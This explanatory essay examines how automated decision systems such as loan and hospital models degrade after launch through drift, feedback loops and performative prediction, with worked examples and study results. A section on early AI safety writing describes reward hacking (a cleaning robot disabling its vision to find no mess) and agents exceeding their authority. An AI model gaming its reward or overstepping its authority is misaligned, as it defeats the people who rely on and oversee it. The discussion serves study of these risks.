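# Why automated decision systems that work today may fail later, and how their later behaviour can be anticipated

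## What makes a problem long-horizon, and what is claimed about it?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that a person would otherwise make. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, hospitals to identify high-risk patients, and governments to sort visa and benefit applications. The category now also includes language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks. An organisation usually tests a system shortly before launch and then relies on it for months or years. During that time, its users and the people it decides about change, and often the software does too. People often claim that solving a problem for the long term is therefore harder than solving it for now. One version of this claim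 is true almost by definition, but the others need evidence.

Lawyers and regulators differ on how much human involvement a decision can have and still count as automated. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) uses "automated decision-making" to mean deciding without human involvement, as in a credit check before a loan. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses the term in the same way in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, uses the term more broadly, to cover "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the amendments,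 the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the definition almost word for word.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers a score or summary that an officer reads before deciding, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover a check that applicants are at least 18, where the regulations clearly require it, because the check does not replace anyone's judgment. This wide definition is useful here because an out-of-date score can mislead a loan officer as easily as it can trigger an automatic refusal.

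### The basic terms, in one loan model

Suppose that in January 2026 a bank starts using a model that estimates the probability that an applicant for a three-year loan will default, meaning fail to repay. The bank approves everyone whose estimate is below 5 per cent. The model's developers fitted it to *training data*, the records of past borrowers whose outcomes they knew. They held back other records as *test data* and compared the model's estimates with what those borrowers had done. Both sets of records usually come from the same branches and the same years.

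The bank wants full repayment. Waiting three years for that result is inconvenient, so the developers may instead train the model to predict missed payments in the first twelve months. These early missed payments are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result the bank cares about, and the proxy works well as long as the two stay correlated.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 1,000 applicants given a 4 per cent risk of default, for example, about 40 should default. A model can lose its calibration and still rank applicants correctly. If a recession doubles everyone's risk, the order of the applicants stays the same, but the 5 per cent cut-off now admits people whose real risk is close to 10 per cent.

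A system's *capability* is what it can do when instructed to, as distinct from what it tends to do. A language model that writes the bank's letters may be able to forge a payslip although it has never done so in ordinary use, and testing its ordinary letters would not reveal this ability. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to keep a system's behaviour within limits, such as a filter, a monitor, an isolated test environment, or a rule that an officer must check every loan above a set amount.

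A system's *context* is everything around it that affects its results, including the applicants, staff, tools, rules and incoming data. *Drift* is change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome. In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs change the data people later use to judge or retrain it. The loan model creates a feedback loop from its first day, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

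### Three kinds of horizon

A problem's horizon is how far ahead its solution must keep working, and people measure it in at least three largely unrelated ways.

One is how long the system stays in service. If the bank plans to keep its model until 2033, the model has to work through seven years of changing wages, interest rates and applicants. Public bodies keep systems for comparable periods. The legal taxonomy *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor.

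Another is the delay before results arrive. A loan made in January 2026 shows its full outcome only in January 2029, so the bank's newest complete results are always three years old. By January 2029 the bank has lent for three more years on the same model's advice. Early defaults give some warning about those later loans, but the bank has complete results for none of them.

The horizon can also be the number of steps in a task. Suppose the bank replaces its model with an agent that asks for payslips, reads them, queries a credit bureau, works out what the applicant can afford, sets the terms and drafts the contract. This may take ten minutes, but it is still a long task when measured in steps, and a figure that the agent misreads on the first payslip can end up in the contract. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. Its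 *task time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

A system's horizon can be long in one sense and short in others. A filter for stolen cards might run for ten years but get its results within days, when customers dispute the charges, so an argument about late results does not apply to it. Nobody can check a claim that long-horizon problems are hard without knowing how the horizon is measured.

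### What a launch test measures

Write the system's performance at time t, on whatever measure its owner has chosen, as

P(t) = F(S(t), X(t), C(t))

where S is the system itself (its code, learned parameters and cut-offs), X is its context and C is its capability. Capability overlaps with the other two, because it depends on the software and on the tools within reach. It earns its own symbol because some failures come from what a system has become able to do, including where its designers regard the change as an improvement.

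A launch test estimates P(0), which is one point of this function. Testing on 100,000 old records instead of 1,000 makes that estimate more precise but does not show how the function changes afterwards. The test also only approximates P(0), because it imitates the real context. Under the Canadian draft of 2024, a test environment may mimic real operation but does not affect real clients, and a system is in production once it does affect them. Real clients' responses to the system, such as learning which answers raise their score, therefore begin after the test.

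The later change splits into two parts:

P(t) − P(0) = [F(S(0), X(t), C(0)) − F(S(0), X(0), C(0))] + [F(S(t), X(t), C(t)) − F(S(0), X(t), C(0))]

The first bracket measures how a change in the world affects the performance of a system that stays the same. The second measures how altering the system or its abilities affects performance in that changed world. If a bank leaves its model alone, the second bracket is zero, but performance can still fall because the world has changed.

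Canada's rules deal with both parts in different ways. Departments must set up tests for bias and other unfair effects before launch, and must then monitor outcomes on a schedule. The Government of Canada's scope guide also lists modifications that bring an older system under the directive as if it were new, including an upgrade of its analytical capabilities, a change in the population of clients, and use for a different service. Security patches do not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system working much as before. Departments decide to make all the listed modifications, so the scheduled monitoring has to catch changes they don't make, such as a rise in unemployment. Where results take a time D to arrive, complete results at time t describe P(t − D).

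### A weak claim and a strong one

A solution that must hold at every moment from launch to some later date T must hold at launch, so the long problem contains the short one. In symbols, the lowest value of P(t) between 0 and T cannot exceed P(0). This version of the claim is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how much harder the long problem is, and it assumes that nobody repairs anything before T.

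The weak form of the claim is that some solutions expire, meaning that a system meets its standard at launch and later falls below it. One expired system is enough to prove this, so the claim is easy to defend, but it isn't very informative without details of how often this happens, how fast, and with how much warning. It also need not be very worrying if the bank can measure again, refit the model and restore its performance, because the long-term problem then differs from the short-term one only in needing a budget for maintenance.

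The strong form of the claim is that the later problem differs in kind from the present one, so success now is poor evidence of success later. If so, maintenance is also in doubt, because the repairs people learned on the earlier problem may not fit the later one. For example, the loan model's good calibration over several years is almost no evidence that the agent replacing it will stay within its authority, because the model only returned a number and had no authority to exceed.

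"Differs in kind" is vague, but a workable test is whether the failures that matter later could have shown up, even in a minor form, in the earlier system. If so, a clean record is some evidence against them, though perhaps not much; otherwise it has no bearing on them. The strong form is a claim about what present success is evidence for, so someone can accept it and still expect the later system to work perfectly well.

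### Early statements of the claim

AI safety researchers set out versions of both forms in the mid-2010s. By "long-term" they mostly meant the years until much more capable systems exist. This matches none of the three horizons above, but it is closest to years in service, applied to a safety method that has to keep working across successive systems rather than to a single machine.

Jacob Steinhardt drew the contrast in a 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He asked whether AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves precautions beyond that. He answered yes to the first question, even in the short term, citing problems that all belong to the weak form. Statistical models, he wrote, tend to be opaque; monolithic, so that changing one part disturbs the rest; fragile, because performance can become arbitrarily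 poor when the data shift; and poorly understood, in that researchers know a model will work on data like its training data but have few practically relevant conditions under which it will work elsewhere. He distinguished this last problem, which concerns predicting future behaviour, from opacity, which concerns how the present system works inside.

Extraordinary engineering was his name for the additional precautions, and here his yes was tentative. He gave four reasons why highly capable AI, by which he meant AI that outperforms people in all or almost all domains, might be unusually hard to control:

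- It may act like an agent, with a far larger space of possible behaviours than designers can foresee.
- Its capabilities may change quickly, which would rule out the usual trial and error.
- It will work in open-ended domains, where no short list of well-understood properties guarantees safety in the way that tensile strength helps to guarantee a bridge.
- It will acquire knowledge more easily than values, because a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions that the system can notice, while a wrong value may never meet any such correction.

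The point about trial and error is the most important one for the strong form, though Steinhardt gave it only one sentence. Trial and error needs a failure that people can see and survive, time to find the cause, and a next version similar enough for the repair to carry over. If a system's abilities grow faster than its developers can complete that cycle, the last condition is not met, and each repair fits a system that is no longer in use. Steinhardt expected such growth because an AI would presumably learn from experience and would probably run at a much faster serial speed than a human. These premises are plausible but not measured. He also limited this half of the essay to risks that could affect a large fraction of the world's population, so it does not directly support a strong claim about loan models.

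A year later Steinhardt was among the co-authors when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, took a more continuous view. Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and they sorted these by where the design went wrong. They illustrated each type with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
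|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every object whether someone has lost it |
| The objective is right but the learning is poor | Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
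| The objective is right but the learning is poor | Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits the gap between a proxy and the intended result. Distributional shift is a change in the context, X, between training and use.

Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to matter more with time, and named three trends that would amplify them: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards; more complex agents and environments; and growing autonomy. On this view the trends enlarge existing problems, so the office robot and its more capable successors share their problems, experiments today are informative, and a productive discussion doesn't need extreme scenarios about superintelligence. However, they also wrote that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in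 a dangerous way, and that this may explain why so few people had studied the problem. If that is right, the strong form holds for this type of failure. A weak agent can pass every test for dangerous reward hacking simply because it is incapable of it, and a developer can learn nothing from its clean record about a stronger agent. In a later Cold Takes post, *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Holden Karnofsky gave four reasons why AI safety could be difficult to measure at all.

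Opinion in the field was divided in 2016. Ariel Conn (2016), in the *Transcript* of an interview with Dario Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, recalled that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on focusing only on short-term issues. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Chris Olah's announcement of the 2016 paper, described the paper's five problems as long-term research questions. Baum (2016) doubted that short-term and long-term issues were fundamentally distinct. If they are not, the strong form loses much of its support.

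MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of highly capable AI, makes the comparison most plainly in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argues that the risks from extraordinarily capable systems "appear to be more difficult and complex" than those from the systems of the time, and so need more lead time. Whether that justifies early work is a separate dispute, and the answer depends largely on how one sorts the work by time horizon, as foldl.me's *Conceptual issues in AI safety* does.

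In these statements, the capable system is a future machine, separate from anything in use. By 2021 that separation had become harder to maintain. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later research agenda that Steinhardt also co-wrote, described machine learning systems as gaining new capabilities while organisations put them to increasingly high-stakes use. C(t) can then change within the service life of a single product. For example, a bank that rents a language model from a supplier may later receive a more capable one under the same contract, while the launch test on file covers only the old model.

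## Why does a model get worse when only the world changes?

If a bank never changes its loan model, the model gives an application the same score in 2030 as in 2026. Its predictions can still become wrong, because different people may apply, or people with a given score may default more often than they used to. The first bracket of the formula for P(t) measures this kind of change.

### Three kinds of drift

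Write x for the inputs a model receives about one case, such as an applicant's income and debts, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if not. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, use "data shift" for any change in this distribution between training and use. It factors in two ways:

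p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, which is what the loan model tries to estimate. The types of drift differ in which factor changes:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The mix of inputs, p(x) | The risk for given inputs | More applicants are self-employed, but the self-employed default as often as before |
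| Prior drift | The base rate, p(y) | The mix of inputs among defaulters, and among repayers | Twice as many borrowers default, but defaulters resemble earlier defaulters |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and outcome | Possibly the mix of inputs and the base rate | Rents rise in cities, so the same income carries more risk there than it did |

These types of drift overlap because a new base rate also changes p(y | x), so it is clearer to reserve "concept drift" for changes in p(y | x) that the base rate can't explain. Covariate drift can make real models worse because they are accurate mainly for the kinds of applicants that were common in their training data. When many unusual applicants arrive, the bank makes more of its decisions using the model's weakest estimates. A model that had learned p(y | x) correctly for every possible applicant would stay calibrated under covariate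 drift.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes an example of concept drift under a different name. A model trained before vaccination to predict deaths from COVID-19 would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated, because a patient with the same scan would then be more likely to survive.

### When the base rate doubles

Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants in the training data defaulted, and that the model correctly gives one applicant a 20 per cent risk. The base rate then doubles to 20 per cent, and nothing else changes. The applicant's risk does not double to 40 per cent. To find the right figure, work in odds, meaning the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Bayes' rule gives

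odds of default given x = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [p(y = 1) / p(y = 0)]

Under prior drift, the first bracket stays the same, but the second rises from 0.10/0.90 (0.111) to 0.20/0.80 (0.25), a factor of 2.25. The applicant's odds therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.5625, and the new probability is 0.5625/1.5625, or 36 per cent.

Every applicant's odds rise by the same factor, so the model's ranking of applicants still holds, but every probability it gives is too low. An applicant the model puts at 5 per cent now has a probability of about 10.6 per cent, and one it puts at 50 per cent has a probability of about 69 per cent.

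If the bank knows the new base rate, it can correct the predictions by multiplying every applicant's odds of default by 2.25, without changing the model. This works only for pure prior drift. If defaults triple among the self-employed and stay level among everyone else, no single factor corrects both groups, and the model also ranks applicants incorrectly.

### Good ranking and bad probabilities in hospitals

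Hospital records show the same split between ranking and probabilities. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses notes taken when a patient arrives at an emergency department to predict whether the hospital will admit the patient. They built the model on 133,814 visits to one hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

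The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's ranking improved, with the AUROC rising from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 over the next six years.

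Bed managers, however, need to know how many beds to provide. Adding up the probabilities for a day's patients gives the expected number of admissions, and the daily bed error is the difference between that number and the actual one, averaged over a quarter. This error rose from about 0.04 beds in the training period to an average of 7.42 later, or roughly one bed in eight, since the hospital recorded about 60 admissions a day. Random errors about individual patients cancel in the sum, but errors in the same direction add up, so with about 200 visits a day, an average error of 3.5 percentage points in one direction puts the total off by seven beds.

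The 0.04 figure exaggerates the contrast because it comes from the same years used to build the model and its confidence interval reaches nearly one bed. The variation within the later years is better evidence. The quarterly error ranged from 0.47 to 13.1 beds, and performance worsened mainly between 2020 and 2022.

A lower base rate may be part of the explanation. About 31 per cent of visits led to admission in the training years, compared with 28 per cent in 2022. A model that still predicted the old rate in 2022 would have overestimated admissions by about five a day. This figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because Williams and colleagues do not divide the error by cause, and patients' complaints and how often they returned also changed. Although the study's title refers to "concept drift", the study uses the term for changes in performance and does not directly test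 whether p(y | x) changed.

That study replayed old records, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. One system predicts which ward patients will deteriorate. In the first six months, its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later averaged 0.71. A slope below the ideal of 1 means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones are too low. Ranking worsened more in a system that used features from medical scans, where the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79.

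Some systems perform almost as well after launch as they did in testing. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) compared live results at three German hospitals with earlier results on past data. The average AUROC at discharge was 94.2 per cent live and 94.8 per cent on the past data. However, the live period fell within the first half of 2021, most of the researchers worked for the supplier, and AUROC does not measure calibration, which could have worsened unnoticed. Changing hospitals lowered performance far more than a few months' delay did, with the average AUROC falling to 86.3 per cent when each hospital's model was run on the other hospitals' patients.

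### Do models age by themselves?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues ran a wider, earlier test in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They applied four standard types of model to each of 32 data sets, covering weather in Basel, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs of model and data set, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they picked a random launch date, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from a random later date. They divided the later error by the error at launch.

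Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs. They did not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The individual patterns are more informative. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In others, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became more spread out, so an average would have hidden the problem.

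Vela and colleagues concluded that this "ageing" is distinct from drift, which can trigger it but does not fully explain it. They had excluded data sets in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly, and had used random launch dates to reduce the influence of drift. They also found that two models could age very differently on the same data.

A simple piece of mathematics limits the claim. For a fixed model f, the expected squared error is

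E[(y − f(x))²]

averaged over p(x, y). If neither f nor p(x, y) changes, this average cannot change either, apart from sampling luck. A frozen model therefore cannot age in an unchanged world, provided that "unchanged" covers the seasons too, since a model fitted in summer may meet different conditions in winter.

The data in the experiment looked stable but were not. A smooth series of outcomes is some evidence that the distribution of outcomes, p(y), is stable, but hardly any evidence that the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, p(y | x), is stable. Suppose a clinic's morning patients wait 20 minutes and its afternoon patients wait 40, until a new rota reverses the two. If equal numbers come at each time, the daily average stays at 30 minutes, but every prediction based on the old pattern is wrong by 20 minutes.

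When Vela and colleagues refitted their own waiting-time model on successive three-month periods, the contributions of patients' age and gender changed in size and even in sign. This is what we would expect if the relation between these features and waiting time was changing, although short samples can produce some of the instability by chance. Choosing launch dates at random averages out the peculiarities of particular years, but it does not remove the effect of such changes, because every simulated model is still tested on data later than its training data.

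Comparing models gives a better argument. On one data set, a neural network broke down after about a year, while a simple regression stayed accurate. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports a similar contrast. All the models lost performance between January 2017 and March 2019, but in projections to 2030 the loss was clinically significant for a neural network and insignificant for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Plausibly, a model gets worse when it relies on a relation that later changes, while another model of the same data may rely on a more durable one. If so, models age only when there is drift, and the choice of model affects how much harm the drift does.

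### How drift monitors work

A drift monitor compares recent data with a reference period and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. The most direct kind tracks the model's errors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing in which staff set limits on normal variation and investigate anything outside them. Tracking errors requires known outcomes, which often arrive late, so many monitors use only the inputs or the model's scores. Tan, Shih and Yang adapted process control at American Express for periods when true outcomes are not yet available (*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, 2025).

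A common measure for inputs is the population stability index, or PSI. The user divides an input into bins and compares the share of reference records in each bin, r, with the share of new records, n:

PSI = Σ (n − r) · ln(n / r)

An input that splits 50–50 in the old data and 70–30 in the new scores about 0.17. Williams and colleagues treat 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as substantial.

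The PSI examines one input at a time. To compare all the inputs at once, Williams and colleagues trained a second model, called a *domain classifier*, to tell visits in 2016–17 from later ones. Its AUROC would have been near 0.5 if the two periods were alike, but it reached 0.701. The visits therefore differed, but this score doesn't measure whether the difference harmed the predictions. The PSI for patients' main complaint has the same limitation, since it exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter of the six years, including quarters in 2018 when the old model still performed about as well as the retrained ones. An alarm on that input would have sounded almost continuously and given bed managers little idea of when the forecasts became bad.

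Subasri and colleagues monitored the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor tests whether recent patients' scores are distributed differently from earlier patients' scores. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and these changes coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. It detected nothing when two hospitals introduced a more sensitive version of another blood test. Subasri and colleagues took this to mean that no shift had occurred, but such a monitor would also detect nothing if the distribution of scores stayed the same while patients with a given score became more or less likely to die. The monitor also found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, though it did find one in April 2020.

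### Missed changes and false alarms

No monitor that uses only inputs or scores can detect pure concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs, p(x), does not. A fixed model's scores depend only on its inputs, so their distribution stays the same too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while the input monitors gave no reliable signal.

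Monitors also raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew 30 daily batches from an unchanging set of census records. With 50 records a day, the PSI crossed Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2 on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it did so on an average of 1.6 of the 30 days. Sampling noise explains most of this. With ten bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18, for 50 records and about 0.045 for 200.

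A monitor that rarely raises an alarm can be just as unhelpful. Singh also tried maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares whole distributions. It rarely raised a false alarm, but it detected almost none of the shifts that Singh introduced into people's ages. The same test worked best for Subasri and colleagues when they applied it to their model's scores, so how well a detector works in one setting is a poor guide to how well it works in another. Singh recommends a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the study's counts are the same with and without it.

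Developers need to count both missed changes and false alarms to choose between detectors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set period after a known change. It counts further alarms in that period as repeats and alarms outside it as false. A hospital can use this scoring on simulated changes, but not in daily use, because it doesn't know the date of the real change.

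### What field studies of monitoring found

Results from Kopanitsa's four systems suggest that monitoring should cover how data reach the model as well as who the patients are. In the ward system, a rise in missing inputs had a standardised association of −0.42 with the calibration slope, compared with −0.05 for a change in patient demographics. Late data also mattered. By contrast, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* names changes in patient characteristics and in how often the outcome occurs as two primary causes of drift.

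The two accounts can both be right, because the meaning of a missing value can change. A missing laboratory result suggests a healthier patient if a doctor saw no need for the test, but not if the laboratory has become slow. The model receives the same blank field in either case. Staff can count blank fields without waiting for outcomes. However, Kopanitsa's evidence is correlational and comes from one organisation, so it does not show that repairing the data supply would have restored calibration.

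Many hospitals do not watch even these simple signs systematically. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 specialists, nearly all in the United States. Most described monitoring as ad hoc, and nearly all the failing models they described were found by chance or through improvised checks. One recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal contacts, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common such failures are.

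There are also few practical accounts from hospitals that do monitor their models. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) make this point in *State of the AI*, writing from the Mayo Clinic, which had released 17 of its own radiology algorithms since 2019. Most of the evidence on how well drift monitors detect problems therefore comes from simulations and replayed records.

### Retraining on a schedule

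Williams and colleagues also tested whether regularly refitting the model on newer data would help. They retrained one version every quarter and another every half-year, each time adding the latest visits to all the earlier ones. Both versions cut the average bed error to about four beds and raised the AUROC to about 0.89, with no detectable difference between the two schedules. The error still rose over the six years in both versions.

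One likely reason is that old records outnumbered new ones. By the end of 2023, the most recent quarter made up only about 3 per cent of the quarterly version's data, so a recent change had little influence on it. But dropping old records can also cause problems. When Vela and colleagues trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a year, its errors varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

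The best amount of history therefore depends on what is changing. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues got the best results by updating their model every 120 days with the latest 60 days of data. They also found that updating in response to detected drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Their test period included the start of the pandemic, when recent records were unusually valuable, and they note that other hospitals would need to find their own settings. In both studies, the models ran on past records, so the results don't reflect how a live system's predictions can affect the data used to retrain it.

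Retraining is also the wrong fix for some problems. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a shift first and treating retraining as one option. For example, if a laboratory's results start arriving late and a hospital retrains its model immediately, the model is fitted to the delay and faces another shift when the results arrive on time again.

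## What happens when a system's decisions change the data it learns from?

Outside events such as a pandemic or a rise in rents can change a model's data, but so can the model itself. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The larger payments cause some of these borrowers to default, and their defaults enter the records that the bank uses to train its next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it forecasts.

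### A distribution that depends on the model

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The usual theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a case z, for example by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself produces:

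PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

A launch test on stored records measures the average loss over D(θ₀), the data distribution produced under θ₀, which is whatever the organisation used before. Failures caused by people's reactions to the new model cannot appear in those records, so the strong form of the long-horizon claim is true of this kind of failure when the test uses stored data. The claim is weaker for a pilot in which people act on the predictions, provided the pilot is large enough. If only 1 per cent of drivers see a route forecast, they will hardly affect the traffic.

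A model is at a *stable point* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is at an *optimal point* if no other model has a lower performative risk. In symbols:

- θ_S is stable if it minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_S), with that distribution held fixed.
- θ_O is optimal if it minimises PR(θ), where the distribution changes along with θ.

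Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable point and the optimal point can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)X, so it moves in the same direction as the forecast. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and heads come up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 per cent, but heads then come up only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only having the lowest possible forecasting error. A lender could also lower its error by charging doubtful borrowers so much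 that nearly all of them default.

### When retraining settles down

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when many drivers follow it. A simpler version has one road and one number. An app announces a delay of θ minutes, some drivers go another way, and the true delay is

30 + εθ minutes

where ε is negative because a longer announced delay keeps more drivers away. After each round, the operator retrains the app by setting the next forecast equal to the delay just observed.

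| Round | ε = −0.5 | ε = −1.2 | ε = −1.2, averaging the last two observed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 15 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 14.16 | 13.68 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 13.01 | 13.87 |
| 4 | 20.63 | 14.39 | 13.47 |
| 5 | 19.69 | 12.73 | 13.60 |

With ε = −0.5, the forecasts settle at 20 minutes, because announcing a 20-minute delay produces a true delay of 20 minutes and each retraining halves the distance from that point. With ε = −1.2, the stable point is about 13.64 minutes, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. The forecasts start only 0.36 minutes away and swing further to either side until the 21st retraining gives a negative delay and the formula no longer makes sense.

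Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this process to converge. If retraining fits each new model exactly to the data that the last one produced, it converges to a single stable point whenever

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data move by one unit.

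The condition follows from tracing a single round. Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, successive models get closer together with each round. For squared error in the traffic example, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition holds when the sensitivity is below 1. The sensitivity is the absolute value of ε, which is 0.5 in the case that settles and 1.2 in the case that does not.

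Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable point exists. Sharp cut-offs like this are common in automated decisions, so the example has some practical relevance.

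"Performative Prediction" tested its theory on 18,357 credit records, in a simulation where applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could make only small adjustments, and diverged when they could make large ones. A version that changed the model in small steps also converged for the smaller adjustments, although none of the tested values met that version's theoretical condition. Failing to meet the condition is therefore a warning that retraining may be unstable, but not proof that it will be.

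Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. In the last column of the table, for example, averaging the last two observed delays makes the swings die out. Using more history slows a model's adjustment to outside drift, but it can stop the model from overreacting to changes that it caused.

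The theory assumes that deploying the same model at any time would produce the same data, so it leaves out drift from other causes. A real organisation sees drift from both its model and other causes at once, and has to separate them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data streams.

### Two loops in intensive care

Doctors use forecasts of a patient's condition to change what happens next, so these forecasts are performative by design. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues use hypothetical examples to describe two ways this can mislead a hospital.

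A model can look wrong because staff acted on its warning and prevented the predicted event. For example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The records then show a high predicted risk and no event. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 40 per cent risk and that treatment halves it. The model predicted 40 events and the hospital sees 20, so in a standard calibration check, the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. A more effective treatment would make this apparent error larger.

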